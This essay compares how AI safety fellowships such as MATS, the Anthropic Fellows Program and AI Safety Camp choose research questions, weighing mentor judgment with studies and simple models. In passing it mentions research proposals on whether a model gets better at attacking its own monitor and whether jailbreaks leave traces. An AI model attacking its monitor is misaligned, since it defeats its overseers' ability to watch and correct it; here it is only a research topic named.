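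Fellows can bring their own ideas into this process only by suggesting changes to a project that a mentor has already listed. In the example, B couldn't have proposed project 4, but she could have tried to move project 3 closer to it. If project 3 was about whether a second model can spot unfaithful reasoning, she might have suggested focusing on reasoning that flatters the user. She would also have needed to convince her teammates.

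Revising a mentor's project gives fellows less freedom than an open pitch session, but the difference may be modest in practice. A revised project starts with a mentor who wanted some version of it done, whereas a pitch from scratch may not find a mentor. I expect that, on average, revised projects keep more of a fellow's thinking than fresh pitches do, at least among fellows new to the field, though nobody seems to have measured this.

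Other MATS mentors change the order of the steps. The Alignment Research Center first pairs each fellow with the mentor who best suits her skills and interests, and then the two discuss projects. Fellows there don't compete for popular projects in a common pool, but each hears mainly about the projects her own mentor has in mind. In a New York University group in winter 2023–24, by contrast, fellows could choose a project and mentor together at the start of the program, or propose their own project if it fitted a mentor's interests.

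One mentor in summer 2026 studied when people can justifiably trust AI systems. He planned to talk through his current research and the fellows' interests, with no formal selection, and aimed to settle on a topic by the second week.

Some programs outside AI safety also set an early deadline like this. Students in the Kavli Summer Program in Astrophysics, for example, have until the end of the first week to choose a project. In *Projects*, the program says students should read the project list before they arrive and pick out five or six that particularly interest them. If a stream sent out its pitches a few weeks early, its fellows could do the same and then spend the trial week trying out projects.

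### Neel Nanda's research sprint

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has people do some research before he decides whether to supervise them. In winter 2023–24 he took 30 trainees into a remote training phase. For three weeks they attended lectures, read papers, watched him do research live and worked on exercises together. They then spent two weeks in pairs on a research sprint. Nanda admitted 10 of the 30 to the main program, where the accepted pairs continued their sprint projects.

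The current version is a little more selective and tests applicants even earlier. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, the announcement for a round that began in autumn 2025, Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. He provides a long list of suggested problems and says he will be more excited about applications that match his interests, but every applicant still has to choose a question before he has agreed to teach them.

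About 32 people then join a five-week online exploration phase. The first three weeks are part-time and largely unstructured. Participants read, go to talks and try projects lasting several days with different partners, which also helps them find a teammate. The last two weeks are a full-time sprint in pairs. About eight people with the best sprint projects go on to twelve weeks in person, where each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for 90 minutes a week.

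*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists an exploration phase from February 2 to March 6, decisions in mid-March, and a research phase from June 1 to August 21. Successful pairs would therefore have about eleven weeks before the research phase, which is plenty of time to read around a question or reconsider it. Nanda's autumn 2025 announcement doesn't commit pairs to their sprint topics, so some may change direction.

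A trial week in the Anthropic stream affects only which project a fellow works on, because she already has her place. In Nanda's sprint, participants are still competing for a place, and three out of four won't get one. He warns that some people find this very stressful. It may also influence which questions they choose, because a pair that needs a good result in two weeks has a reason to avoid a question that would take two months to produce results, even if it's the better question. But Nanda can judge a fellow's idea by two weeks of evidence, whereas a mentor at a pitch session has to rely mostly on the description.

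Sprint participants whom Nanda doesn't take may still be able to continue their projects. In one earlier round, he helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprints, and five found other mentors at MATS. Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, said before summer 2026 that he would interview participants whom Nanda couldn't take.

The sprint may also work as a second way into the program more generally, but the evidence is unclear. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, an analysis of the summer 2026 applications, reports that 23 of Nanda's trainees also appeared in the regular admissions process. Of these, 13 (57 percent) received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 19 percent of all applicants who reached the final stage of the empirical track. Eight of the 13 hadn't passed the regular scoring at the previous stage. MATS cautions that some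 of these rankings may come from Nanda's own selection, so they are limited evidence that other mentors value the sprint highly. Nanda's stream has about eight places, so his selection could account for a large share of the 13.

### AI Safety Camp's proposal review

AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program, scopes projects before forming teams. For the 2026 edition, which ran from January to April, prospective project leads had to submit proposals by September 28, 2025. They needed some research experience, such as a year of a PhD or an earlier fellowship, but they could base a proposal on someone else's idea if they cited it and understood why it mattered.

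The camp's organizers promised everyone who applied on time written comments and at least one call about their proposal. The organizer whose ideas were closest to the applicant's led the effort to improve the proposal, and the camp also asked former project leads and a few other trusted people for feedback. Applicants then had until October 19 to revise, and the organizers judged only the revised version.

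The organizers judged applications on four criteria. The first was how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded. The second was whether a remote team could finish it in three months, and the organizers encouraged very ambitious applicants to set a smaller goal for the camp. The third was the harm the project might do, and the organizers would reject one that they expected to advance AI capabilities more than safety. The fourth was whether the applicant had the skills, commitment and time to lead a team, which would take at least ten hours a week.

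The camp planned to publish the accepted projects on October 25 and then invite applications to join them. Leads reviewed the applications, interviewed candidates and had until December 21 to choose their teams. By the opening weekend on January 10, every participant should have known their project's question, lead and teammates.

Team members at the camp therefore match with a project and its lead in a single step. Each lead chooses from the project's applicants, with no central assignment that minimizes a sum of ranks. If A, B and C all apply to project 1 and its lead has one place, the lead picks one of them, and the other two need to have applied elsewhere. Potential teammates see only the ideas that the organizers have accepted, so nobody spends a trial week on a project that turns out to have no sponsor. But members also can't test a project before they join, and the lead and organizers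 have already spent weeks refining the question by the time members see it.

The review takes a lot of staff time. The ninth camp, in early 2024, had 159 participants and two staff. AI Safety Camp said that giving individual feedback on every proposal was the biggest bottleneck in its system, and asked for volunteers who knew particular research areas to help.

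## How much time does a ready-made question save?

AI Safety Camp's organizers and project leads spend weeks refining each question, so team members can start work on it almost immediately. A fellow in another program gets some of this benefit when her mentor gives her a question, which probably saves her a week or two. That matters a lot in a ten-week program, but much less if a long extension follows.

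### Before the first informative experiment

An experiment is informative if the fellow's next step depends on the result. To run an informative experiment in the invented study of misleading hints, she has to read enough to know what researchers have already found about faithful reasoning, and check that nobody has answered her question or is about to. She also needs problems with known answers and models that show their reasoning. Then she has to estimate the cost and run a quick pilot on a few hundred problems.

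Estimating the cost is usually quick. Suppose the full study needs 35,000 responses of about 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word) and the model costs $10 per million tokens. That comes to 70 million tokens, or $700. Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing, so a fellow could easily afford this. Someone paying for the study herself might start with a tenth of the responses.

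An experienced researcher can do all of this in a few days. Ethan Perez, a safety researcher at Anthropic, describes his habits in an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*. In a new area, he reads quickly and moves on to experiments if he finds nothing relevant within a day. After about a day of experiments, he writes up the results and the motivation and asks other researchers for comments. If another group seems to be doing something similar, he recommends a 30-minute chat with them, and he finds that they are almost always working on a somewhat different problem.

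Perez was slower early on, when he would spend a month reading and thinking about what to work on. His current approach depends on quick experiments, such as sending prompts to an existing model. Evan Hubinger, who worked with him on one project, spent a week thinking about which "model organism" to build, meaning a model deliberately trained to show some failure so that researchers can study it. He couldn't have learned from a pilot experiment which failure was most worth demonstrating.

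Perez mostly describes how he checks a single idea, and choosing among many takes longer. Lawrence Chan wrote in *What I would do if I wasn't at ARC Evals* that if he returned to technical safety research, he would probably spend at least two weeks working out what was most worth doing. He had already done such research with some success, so a newcomer would presumably need longer or choose less well.

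A mentor has often done much of this work before the fellow arrives, usually for the mentor's own research. The table shows what a reasonably well-prepared project might include.

| Step | What the mentor provides | What the fellow still does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The few papers that matter most | Reads them |
| Checking novelty | Knowledge of who else works on the problem | Looks for very recent work |
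| Data and models | Code or a dataset from an earlier project | Gets it running and fills gaps |
| Cost | A rough budget | Recalculates it for her own design |
| Pilot | Sometimes a first result | Repeats it or runs her own |

Many projects come with less than a complete package. Evan Fields's genome-model project, for example, comes without labeled data. Even with a complete package, the fellow still has a lot to learn. Neel Nanda divides research into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. A ready-made question saves the fellow most of the first stage, but she still has to explore the problem before she can form sensible hypotheses about it.

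Knowledge of earlier work may be the most valuable thing a mentor can pass on. MATS's review of a 2024 extension phase describes new fellows who were extending a former fellow's research but did not know about it at first. An early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

### The cost of dropped ideas

A fellow who looks for her own question may have to scope several before settling on one. *How (not) to choose a research project* describes how Garrett, Chu and Johannes, three fellows in an early MATS cohort, went through three rounds of project selection in three weeks. They first wanted a general method for turning intuitive concepts, such as roundness, into precise definitions. Their mentor, John Wentworth, called this "the best he's heard yet," but they dropped it after reading a book on probability theory and talking to another researcher. Their second idea was to improve on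 information theory. They dropped that too when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, asked for a concrete example of how it would help and they didn't have one.

The third idea was to study which parts of a language model change when further training makes it more inclined to pursue goals. A commenter on their post thought this was probably also too hard to work on directly.

The three had avoided reading about existing research directions so that they wouldn't anchor on them, but later thought they should have looked. Their mentor's opinion of the first idea didn't save them time, though a mentor's reading list might have saved them some.

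A rough calculation shows how much dropped ideas can matter. Suppose a fellow needs three working days to check an idea of her own, and one idea in three survives. On average she will check three ideas, which takes nine days. Now suppose she can check a mentor's project in two days, because the reading and data are mostly in place, and two in three survive. She will check 1.5 projects on average, which takes three days.

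With these invented numbers, the ready-made question saves her six working days. Half of that saving comes from the mentor's projects being more likely to survive checking. If only one in three of them survived, she would spend six days checking them and save only three days.

### Two weeks out of ten, or out of 36

Two weeks of scoping take up 20 percent of a ten-week program such as ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, England. With a six-month extension, a ten-week program lasts 36 weeks, and the same two weeks take up less than 6 percent.

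Scoping takes the largest share of the fellowship for part-time fellows. SPAR scheduled its spring 2026 round to last three months, or about 13 weeks. A fellow working ten hours a week would need eight of those weeks for 80 hours of scoping, which is two weeks of full-time work. That would leave five weeks for the research, so it makes sense that SPAR asks mentors to post projects in advance.

Fellows can't count on an extension, though. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 MATS fellows applied for one and 36 got one. MATS based its decisions on mentors' endorsements, outside funding and the grade on a research plan due halfway through the ten-week program. A fellow who spent the first two weeks finding a question had only three weeks to work on it before the deadline.

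Most of the fellows who got the extension seem to have needed it. They generally told MATS that after ten weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. About 75 percent eventually published something, including blog posts and code, although MATS relied partly on surveys that at most half of them answered. An extra week or two in the main program would have helped, but probably wouldn't have been enough for most to finish a paper.

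Programs can also limit the time that fellows spend on scoping. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, sets aside the first week, about 8 percent of the program, for participants to evaluate a handful of projects and state their preferences. Teams of three or four then have 12 weeks to write and submit a paper. AI Safety Hub (2023), which ran an earlier version of the program, reported that at least three of its teams got papers into workshops after 12 weeks of research. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, staff develop project ideas with fellows after making final offers, so some of the scoping could happen before the program starts.

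Fellows can take much longer when nobody sets a limit. Jaime Sevilla's *My experience on a summer research programme* describes a largely self-directed program on questions about the long-term future, including AI. Most fellows spent their first weeks selecting a project, and some produced no written output because they were exploring new directions. Exploring may have been a good use of their summer, but having nothing written would be a poor result in a program like LASR Labs, where the goal is a paper.

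### Less pivoting at MATS

Few programs seem to publish how many weeks fellows spend on scoping or how many projects fellows abandon. The closest evidence comes from two MATS cohorts, whose fellows reported their obstacles to a career in AI safety at the beginning and end of the program.

In summer 2023, more fellows named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the program than at the beginning. The following winter, the number fell during the program, but it was still the most common obstacle at the end, named by over 60 percent of fellows. MATS thought this change suggested that the winter fellows had focused more deliberately on a publishable project instead of pivoting repeatedly or doing work they couldn't publish, which matched what staff had seen.

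If that's right, fellows benefit from settling on a question and sticking to it, but it doesn't follow that the mentor should choose the question. Mentors may not have chosen more often in winter than in summer. About a quarter of the summer fellows told MATS that they had "total creative control" over their research direction, another quarter were assigned a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. The most common arrangement in winter was also in between, with mentors and fellows shaping the project together. MATS doesn't break down the obstacle figures by who chose the project in either cohort.

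A lot else changed between the two cohorts. The research phase grew from eight weeks to ten, which gave fellows more time to finish a paper. Sixteen of the 23 winter mentors were new. Research managers began weekly check-ins, and MATS paid for coding tests to help some mentors choose among applicants. The share of fellows who had a PhD or were working on one rose from 23 to 28 percent.

The survey also measured the obstacles fellows perceived rather than what they published. MATS suggested that the summer fellows might have learned about obstacles they had underestimated. For example, a fellow who finds out in August how many papers other job applicants have may start to worry about her publication record, even if she has just finished her first paper.

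Pivoting doesn't always mean something has gone wrong. In a comment on the summer results, a MATS team member explained that some mentors played down research output and encouraged fellows to pivot often to develop better taste. Fellows with an assigned question can also pivot, for example by changing the method every two weeks.

### The Anthropic Fellows' papers

The Anthropic Fellows Program has some of the best publication figures of any fellowship. In its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80 percent of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The projects start as mentors' pitches, so the mentors' questions may have contributed to this rate, but the rate alone doesn't show that they did.

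But the fellows also have four months of full-time work and up to about $60,000 each for computing. They have passed technical assessments and interviews, they work closely with Anthropic's researchers, and the program aims for a public output. With these advantages, they might have written nearly as many papers on their own questions, and the program has no comparison group of fellows who tried to do so.

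A more recent figure is lower. In the announcement for its January 2027 cohort, Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of the more than 200 fellows since early 2025 have published work from their fellowship. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and the newest fellows have had less time to publish. The reported rate can apparently differ by 15 points without any obvious change in who proposes the questions.

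Researchers also supplied the projects for a 2025 summer program run by EleutherAI, an open research group, but this program had no budget. Two of its 12 projects stopped after the first week, and 99 of 142 participants were still active at the end. The program led to at least four workshop papers. That's a good result without funding, but it suggests that participants need a lot of other support to turn a researcher's question into a paper.

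### When a ready-made question costs time

An assigned question as broad as whether models reason faithfully saves the fellow almost no time, and the fellow may lose some guessing what the mentor had in mind.

A fellow given a ready-made question also depends more on the mentor if only the mentor knows why the project matters or which approaches have already failed. One MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 worked remotely and, in the last two or three weeks, met their mentor only once a week, for 20 to 30 minutes. The fellow got almost no help over Slack and worked mostly alone. Waiting two days for an answer on three occasions would use up the six days that the ready-made question saved in the earlier calculation. Former MATS fellows advise people entering the extension to plan for their mentor's absence, because mentors engage much less at that stage.

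A poor fit can waste far more time if the fellow discovers it late, as the MATS fellow with two mentors did. Some fellows in summer 2023 switched streams to find a better match. For the next cohort, MATS had each mentor write a statement about their style and expectations so that applicants could rule themselves out.

Suppose a fellow gives up an assigned project after five weeks and has to start again, losing 25 working days. If ready-made questions otherwise save six days, they still save time on average unless they raise the chance of such a failure by more than 24 percentage points (6 divided by 25). That would be a large increase, so assigning questions probably saves time overall. A five-day trial week guards against the worst cases and adds only about two days, because in this example the fellow would have spent about three days checking projects anyway.

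## Are mentors better at telling which questions are worth pursuing?

In the earlier calculation, a ready-made question saved six days. Three of those days came from assuming that two in three of a mentor's projects survive checking, compared with one in three of a fellow's own ideas. Nobody seems to have tested whether mentors pick better by showing them and fellows the same list of safety projects, carrying the projects out, and comparing their picks. Most people in the field would probably still find the assumption plausible, since mentors have read more, run more experiments and watched more projects fail. The nearest evidence is one study of how often safety researchers agree about proposals, and two studies of how well researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text, predict results.

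Judging whether a question is worth pursuing means judging its importance (how much the answer would matter), its feasibility (whether the fellow can get a clear answer in the time she has), and its novelty (whether anyone has already answered it).

A mentor could be much better than a fellow at one of these and no better at another. In the invented study of misleading hints, a mentor who has followed the subject for three years knows which groups have already counted how often models mention their hints, while a fellow might need two days of reading to find out. The mentor may also guess that recent models ignore most hints, though the fellow can learn that by running a pilot in an afternoon. Neither can look up whether the answer matters, because that depends on whether companies will rely on written reasoning to catch dangerous behavior a few years from now, and experienced people disagree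 about that. The mentor's advantage is therefore most plausible for novelty and feasibility, which a fellow can also check if she has time.

### How often safety researchers agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge safety proposals the way experienced researchers do. Building the test first required measuring how much the researchers agree with each other, and that result is more relevant to mentors.

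They started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows. They used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to generate questions that might have prompted these proposals, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote new proposals for each question. Several rounds of filtering left 45 questions with three proposals each. One proposal would test whether a model gets better at attacking the system that monitors it if it can observe side effects such as delays.

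Ten researchers from MATS and Constellation, a research center, rated the 135 proposals. They had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. For each question, four of them independently scored the three proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. A 5 meant an idea worthy of a mentor in Anthropic's program, a 3 meant a typical fellow's idea, and a 1 meant typical chatbot output. Ranking mentors' ideas above fellows' was an assumption, which the study couldn't test because a model had written every proposal.

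On a first reading, two researchers comparing the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues counted only preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion. It reached 83 percent when they also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, but only 18 comparisons met that standard.

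The finished test keeps only clear cases of this kind. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with no proposal in more than ten pairs. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference serves as the correct answer, or label. To estimate how well a human expert would do, the team sampled scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. Those scores matched the label in 77 percent of 85 pairs, and the other seven pairs were excluded because the scores were tied. Using only people who had scored both proposals is stricter and gives 83 percent, but it covers just 50 pairs.

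The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time, and the team couldn't distinguish the other models' scores from guessing. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Still, a fellow without a mentor couldn't have got an opinion equivalent to a mentor's from any of these models.

AI systems do much better when someone else has chosen the problem. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a set research problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve it. The best model beat the best attempts by human experts. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. These skills may not be as separate in people, but the results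 are a reason to be careful about inferring that a mentor who designs excellent experiments must also be good at choosing what to study.

The 77 percent is the rate at which researchers matched a colleague's opinion, on pairs that the team selected because the colleague's opinion was strong. It doesn't measure how often experienced researchers are right, because the study doesn't follow any of the 50 proposals to see whether it succeeds. A single person also set 38 of the 92 labels. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the raters had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. A mentor who has thought about a project for months should be able to judge it better than these raters could.

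The ten raters weren't a panel of mentors, either. Somebody with six months of experience is closer to a fellow than a mentor, and a few of the raters may have recently been fellows, so the study doesn't measure a gap between the two groups. It does suggest that a few years in the field don't lead people to the same quick verdict on two reasonable proposals.

The recorded discussions help explain why. The team had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The largest group, 23 percent, came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would still work in new settings. Another 21 percent arose because the two researchers weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

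In one case, a researcher's favorite proposal was to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) leave detectable traces. She liked it because it was simple and a natural first step. Her partner found it unoriginal and preferred a different proposal. After talking it over, they understood each other but kept their rankings.

More reading would settle the disagreements about earlier work, and an experiment could settle many of those about facts. A mentor is likely to win most arguments of both kinds. But neither reading nor experiments would have settled the argument about jailbreaks, because the two researchers wanted different things from a project. When a mentor overrules a fellow's preference like that, there is no strong reason to expect a better project.

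*TASTE* provides less evidence about feasibility. The instructions told the researchers not to worry if an idea was somewhat too big for a four-month project, because someone would adjust its scope later. This may have influenced which proposals they preferred. When five AI models compared the proposals in each pair, the researchers tended to prefer the ones the models considered more novel (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) and harder to complete (0.29 to 0.42). The researchers' choices were only weakly related to the models' views on importance. A fellow with twelve weeks has to consider scope when choosing a project, so she may need to rank the proposals differently.

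### Whether experts can foresee results

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' predictions with actual results. The experts saw pairs of competing ideas from published AI papers, such as two methods for jailbreaking a model, with the results removed, and predicted which idea had scored better on the papers' benchmarks. Twenty-five NLP researchers, who had written an average of about 19 papers each, made predictions for 45 pairs. Five researchers with a background in the topic judged each pair.

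The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 percent, which is about what coin tosses would give. Wen and colleagues also combined the answers of the most accurate researcher on each topic, which raised the score to 60 percent. This is weak evidence that some experts do better than chance, because choosing the best person afterwards rewards luck. If five people tossed coins over nine pairs, the luckiest would get about 69 percent right on average.

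The experts agreed with each other slightly more than chance would explain. Individual votes matched the majority 75.1 percent of the time, but random voting would produce about 69 percent because each vote counts toward its own majority. The experts' shared preferences didn't make them more accurate, and some may have misled them, since they often favored ideas with more complicated mathematics that worked less well.

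Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, and 77 percent of the full set of 1,585 (unrelated to the 77 percent in *TASTE*). The written descriptions therefore contained useful clues that the experts missed. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which trains models on similar pairs from public leaderboards, assumes that researchers routinely form useful intuitions from earlier work. Any such intuitions the NLP experts had did not help them on these pairs.

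This result counts against the idea that experience lets a mentor see which projects will work, but less strongly than it first appears. The sample was only 45 pairs, and experts with a true accuracy of 60 percent could easily have got just 22 right. Wen and colleagues call these pairs challenging, and their own system did worse on them than on the full set. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction. Someone had also already judged both ideas in every pair worth testing, so the study didn't measure how well experts reject hopeless ideas, a task that is easier and perhaps more valuable.

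The test also covers only part of what a mentor has to judge. It involves predicting which of two methods will win, and many safety projects don't compare methods. In the hint study, the fellow would have a result to report whether models mentioned their hints 10 percent of the time or 80. A mentor who can't predict the number could still know that the question is worth asking and that twelve weeks are enough to answer it.

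In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) followed research ideas through to finished projects. The ideas came from an earlier study in which NLP experts had scored project proposals, some written by researchers and some by an AI system. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea from the researcher's preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on their projects and each wrote a short paper. Other experts then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

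| Average score out of 10 | Idea alone | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Researchers' ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Experts who saw only the ideas preferred the AI's, while those who saw the results gave the researchers' ideas higher average scores. With 43 projects, the difference in scores after the results could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell by significantly more. Si and colleagues also report that, in most cases, an idea's score before the project was only weakly related to its score afterwards.

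The comments suggest that the first reviewers went wrong because many of them imagined that the method would work and scored the proposal accordingly, although one admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict." They also rarely thought about missing comparisons or computing costs, which the second group noticed once they had experiments to look at. A mentor reading a fellow's one-page proposal is in much the same position as the first group.

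The researchers' own ideas held up better on average, perhaps partly because the researchers had a better sense of what is practical. Six of the 24 AI ideas called for people to evaluate a model's output, and the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead. None of the 19 ideas from researchers needed that change. This modestly supports taking questions from people who have run projects before.

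This evidence is weaker support for letting such people rank questions, because an average can stay the same while the individual rankings are badly wrong. But different people reviewed the ideas each time, so disagreement among reviewers must partly explain why early and late scores were only weakly related. All the ideas were also about prompting, and their results may be easier or harder to predict than those of, say, an experiment that trains a model.

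In both studies, experts looked briefly at someone else's idea. A mentor who assigns a project is usually judging their own idea, which they know much better but are less likely to judge impartially, so it helps if other people review the project before a fellow gets it. Anthropic's program does this. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues secretly entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round for the program's January 2026 cohort. One came last of 74. The other came 37th, ahead of 36 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. None of the selectors noticed that a model had written either. Perhaps half of the researchers' proposals were weaker than a good AI-written one, or perhaps the selectors were too rushed to tell. Neither explanation supports accepting a question just because a mentor pitched it.

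### How much better judgment is worth

Suppose mentors do judge ideas better than fellows. A simple model shows roughly how the gain from letting mentors choose depends on how accurate each group is and how many ideas there are to choose from.

Give every idea a true quality, and let a judge give it a score. Assume that quality and score are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and they rise together in a straight line on average, with correlation r. A judge with r = 1 is perfect, and one with r = 0 is guessing. If the judge compares two ideas picked at random, the probability of giving the better one the higher score is

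1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. To find r for a judge who is right 77 percent of the time, subtract 0.5 to get 0.27, multiply by π to get 0.848, and take the sine, which is 0.75. For a judge who is right 60 percent of the time, r is about 0.31.

Suppose the judge now picks a favorite from five ideas whose scores are random draws from a bell curve. On average, the favorite's score will be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Its true quality will average r times as far above the mean, because some of the high score is the judge's error.

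| Accuracy on a random pair (hypothetical) | r | Gain from best of 2 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.15 |

With five ideas to choose from, the better judge ends up with a project about half a standard deviation higher in quality than the weaker judge's. On average, the weaker judge's choice would beat about 60 percent of the ideas in the pool, and the better judge's about 75 percent. The weaker judge would need to choose from roughly 250 ideas to do as well as the better judge does with five. A fellow who doubts her own judgment would therefore gain more from running a pilot or talking to someone who knows the area, either of which could improve it, than from thinking up more ideas.

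Both accuracies are hypothetical. They match two figures from *TASTE*, but those figures measure agreement with a label on pairs with a clear favorite, while the formula requires accuracy about true quality on random pairs. An accuracy of 77 percent on random pairs would be impressive for a mentor. The gap between mentor and fellow may also be smaller than 17 points, particularly at MATS, which tests applicants to its empirical track for research taste. The model also assumes that quality is a single number and that both judges choose from the same pool. If a few projects matter far more than the rest, the bell curve is the wrong shape, and what matters is whether mentors can spot those few.

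Under the model, the 53 percent agreement in *TASTE* is also compatible with some skill. If two judges make independent errors, the correlation between their scores is r². Two judges with r = 0.31 would have a correlation of about 0.1 and would agree on about 53 percent of pairs, even though each picks the better idea 60 percent of the time. High agreement could also come from shared mistakes, such as overrating complicated mathematics, so only finished projects can show how accurate the judges are.

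The calculation doesn't depend on who thought of the five ideas. If a fellow brings five and the mentor picks one, the project gains the same 0.87 as if the mentor had chosen from a pool of their own with the same average quality. Better judgment is a good reason for mentors to have a say in the choice, but joint shaping also gives them one. It favors assigned questions only if mentors' ideas are better to begin with, or if fellows can't come up with several decent ones in time. If a fellow picks her own favorite and brings only that one, the project gains 0.36, and the mentor can only improve the idea or turn it down.

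## Does choosing one's own question teach research taste?

A mentor who picks the best of a fellow's five ideas improves the project, but the fellow may leave the program no better at picking ideas. She might learn more by making the choice herself, though Neel Nanda has made the most detailed case that she would learn faster by letting someone else choose at first.

### Nanda's argument

Nanda compares developing research taste to training a neural network. The network's predictions are poor at first and improve as training corrects for the error in each one. A researcher's intuition improves similarly, at a rate that depends on how many of her decisions she sees the results of and how much she learns from each.

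Some research skills provide far more of these results than others. Nanda sorts them by how long a researcher waits for feedback.

| Wait for feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing and debugging code, interpreting a single experiment |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts, exploring without getting stuck, writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment, knowing when to change direction, spotting bad ideas without trying them |
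| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

In twelve weeks, a fellow may correct her code hundreds of times. But if she chose her own question, she gets feedback on that choice about once, possibly after the program has ended. That feedback is also hard to interpret, because a project can fail due to a poor question, faulty code or bad luck.

A mentor can shorten the wait for feedback by telling a fellow within minutes whether an idea is promising and why. Nanda likens this to supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. Finding out by doing the research is more like reinforcement learning, in which the learner acts and then waits for a reward.

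He concludes that beginners should first practice the skills with quick feedback and work around the ones they lack. For an early project, he tells them to "cheat" by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

The argument also assumes that getting better at one kind of research decision helps with the others. Nanda thinks it often does, because good judgment is fairly general. If he's wrong, a fellow could spend twelve weeks learning to choose experiments and be no better at choosing questions. He bases his view on experience, and nobody seems to have tested it on fellows. There is some reason for doubt, since the AI models that design excellent political science studies mostly fail to pick better questions, though people may learn differently.

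Ethan Perez gives similar advice on first projects in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. When he assesses collaborators, he gives roughly 70 percent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20 percent to driving the project's direction, half of which is for day-to-day decisions. He weights execution even more heavily when someone is new and he has scoped the project. He advises junior researchers to accept a senior colleague's general direction and explore within it, for example by figuring out which methods are most likely to succeed. He thinks most people can get good at the skills he lists with 6 to 18 months of practice, so a fellowship covers only the beginning of that period.

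How well this advice suits a fellow depends on the job she wants. Rohin Shah's *FAQ* (2021) distinguishes research leads, who generate agendas, from research helpers, who mostly carry out the leads' projects and need less research experience. An assigned project is good practice for a helper. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that open-ended, exploratory research is key to becoming a lead, and that the alternatives to a PhD usually train leads much worse. But he thinks a PhD isn't the best preparation for most roles, and he advises people who want to be strong empirical contributors to start as engineers on a great team.

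### What a mentor's verdict is worth

A mentor's verdicts come quickly, but some of them are wrong. Information theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose half of a fellow's ideas are good, and her mentor calls each one good or bad and is right with probability p. Each verdict then carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, where one bit is what a perfectly reliable verdict would give her. If the mentor is right 77 percent of the time, a verdict carries 0.22 bits, so she needs between four and five of them to match one certain answer. If the mentor is right 60 percent of the time, a verdict carries only 0.03 bits, and she needs 34.

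Suppose she asks about five ideas a week for twelve weeks. Sixty verdicts from the better mentor would be worth about 13 certain answers, while sixty from the weaker one would be worth fewer than two. Her own project would give her at most one certain answer, and probably less, since its outcome depends on much besides the question. She would therefore learn much faster from a good mentor than from experience, but only slightly faster from a mediocre one.

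The calculation leaves out the mentor's reasons, which can be worth more than the verdict because the fellow can apply them to other ideas. It also assumes the mentor's errors are independent, but a mentor who overrates complicated mathematics will keep making the same mistake, and the fellow will learn to make it too. Nanda himself warns that many mentors have poor taste, or taste that doesn't suit the field.

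More importantly, a fellow who takes an assigned question gets these verdicts only if she also proposes ideas of her own. Nanda's argument supports showing a mentor lots of ideas. It supports assigned questions only because they let a fellow do this without her project depending on how good those ideas are.

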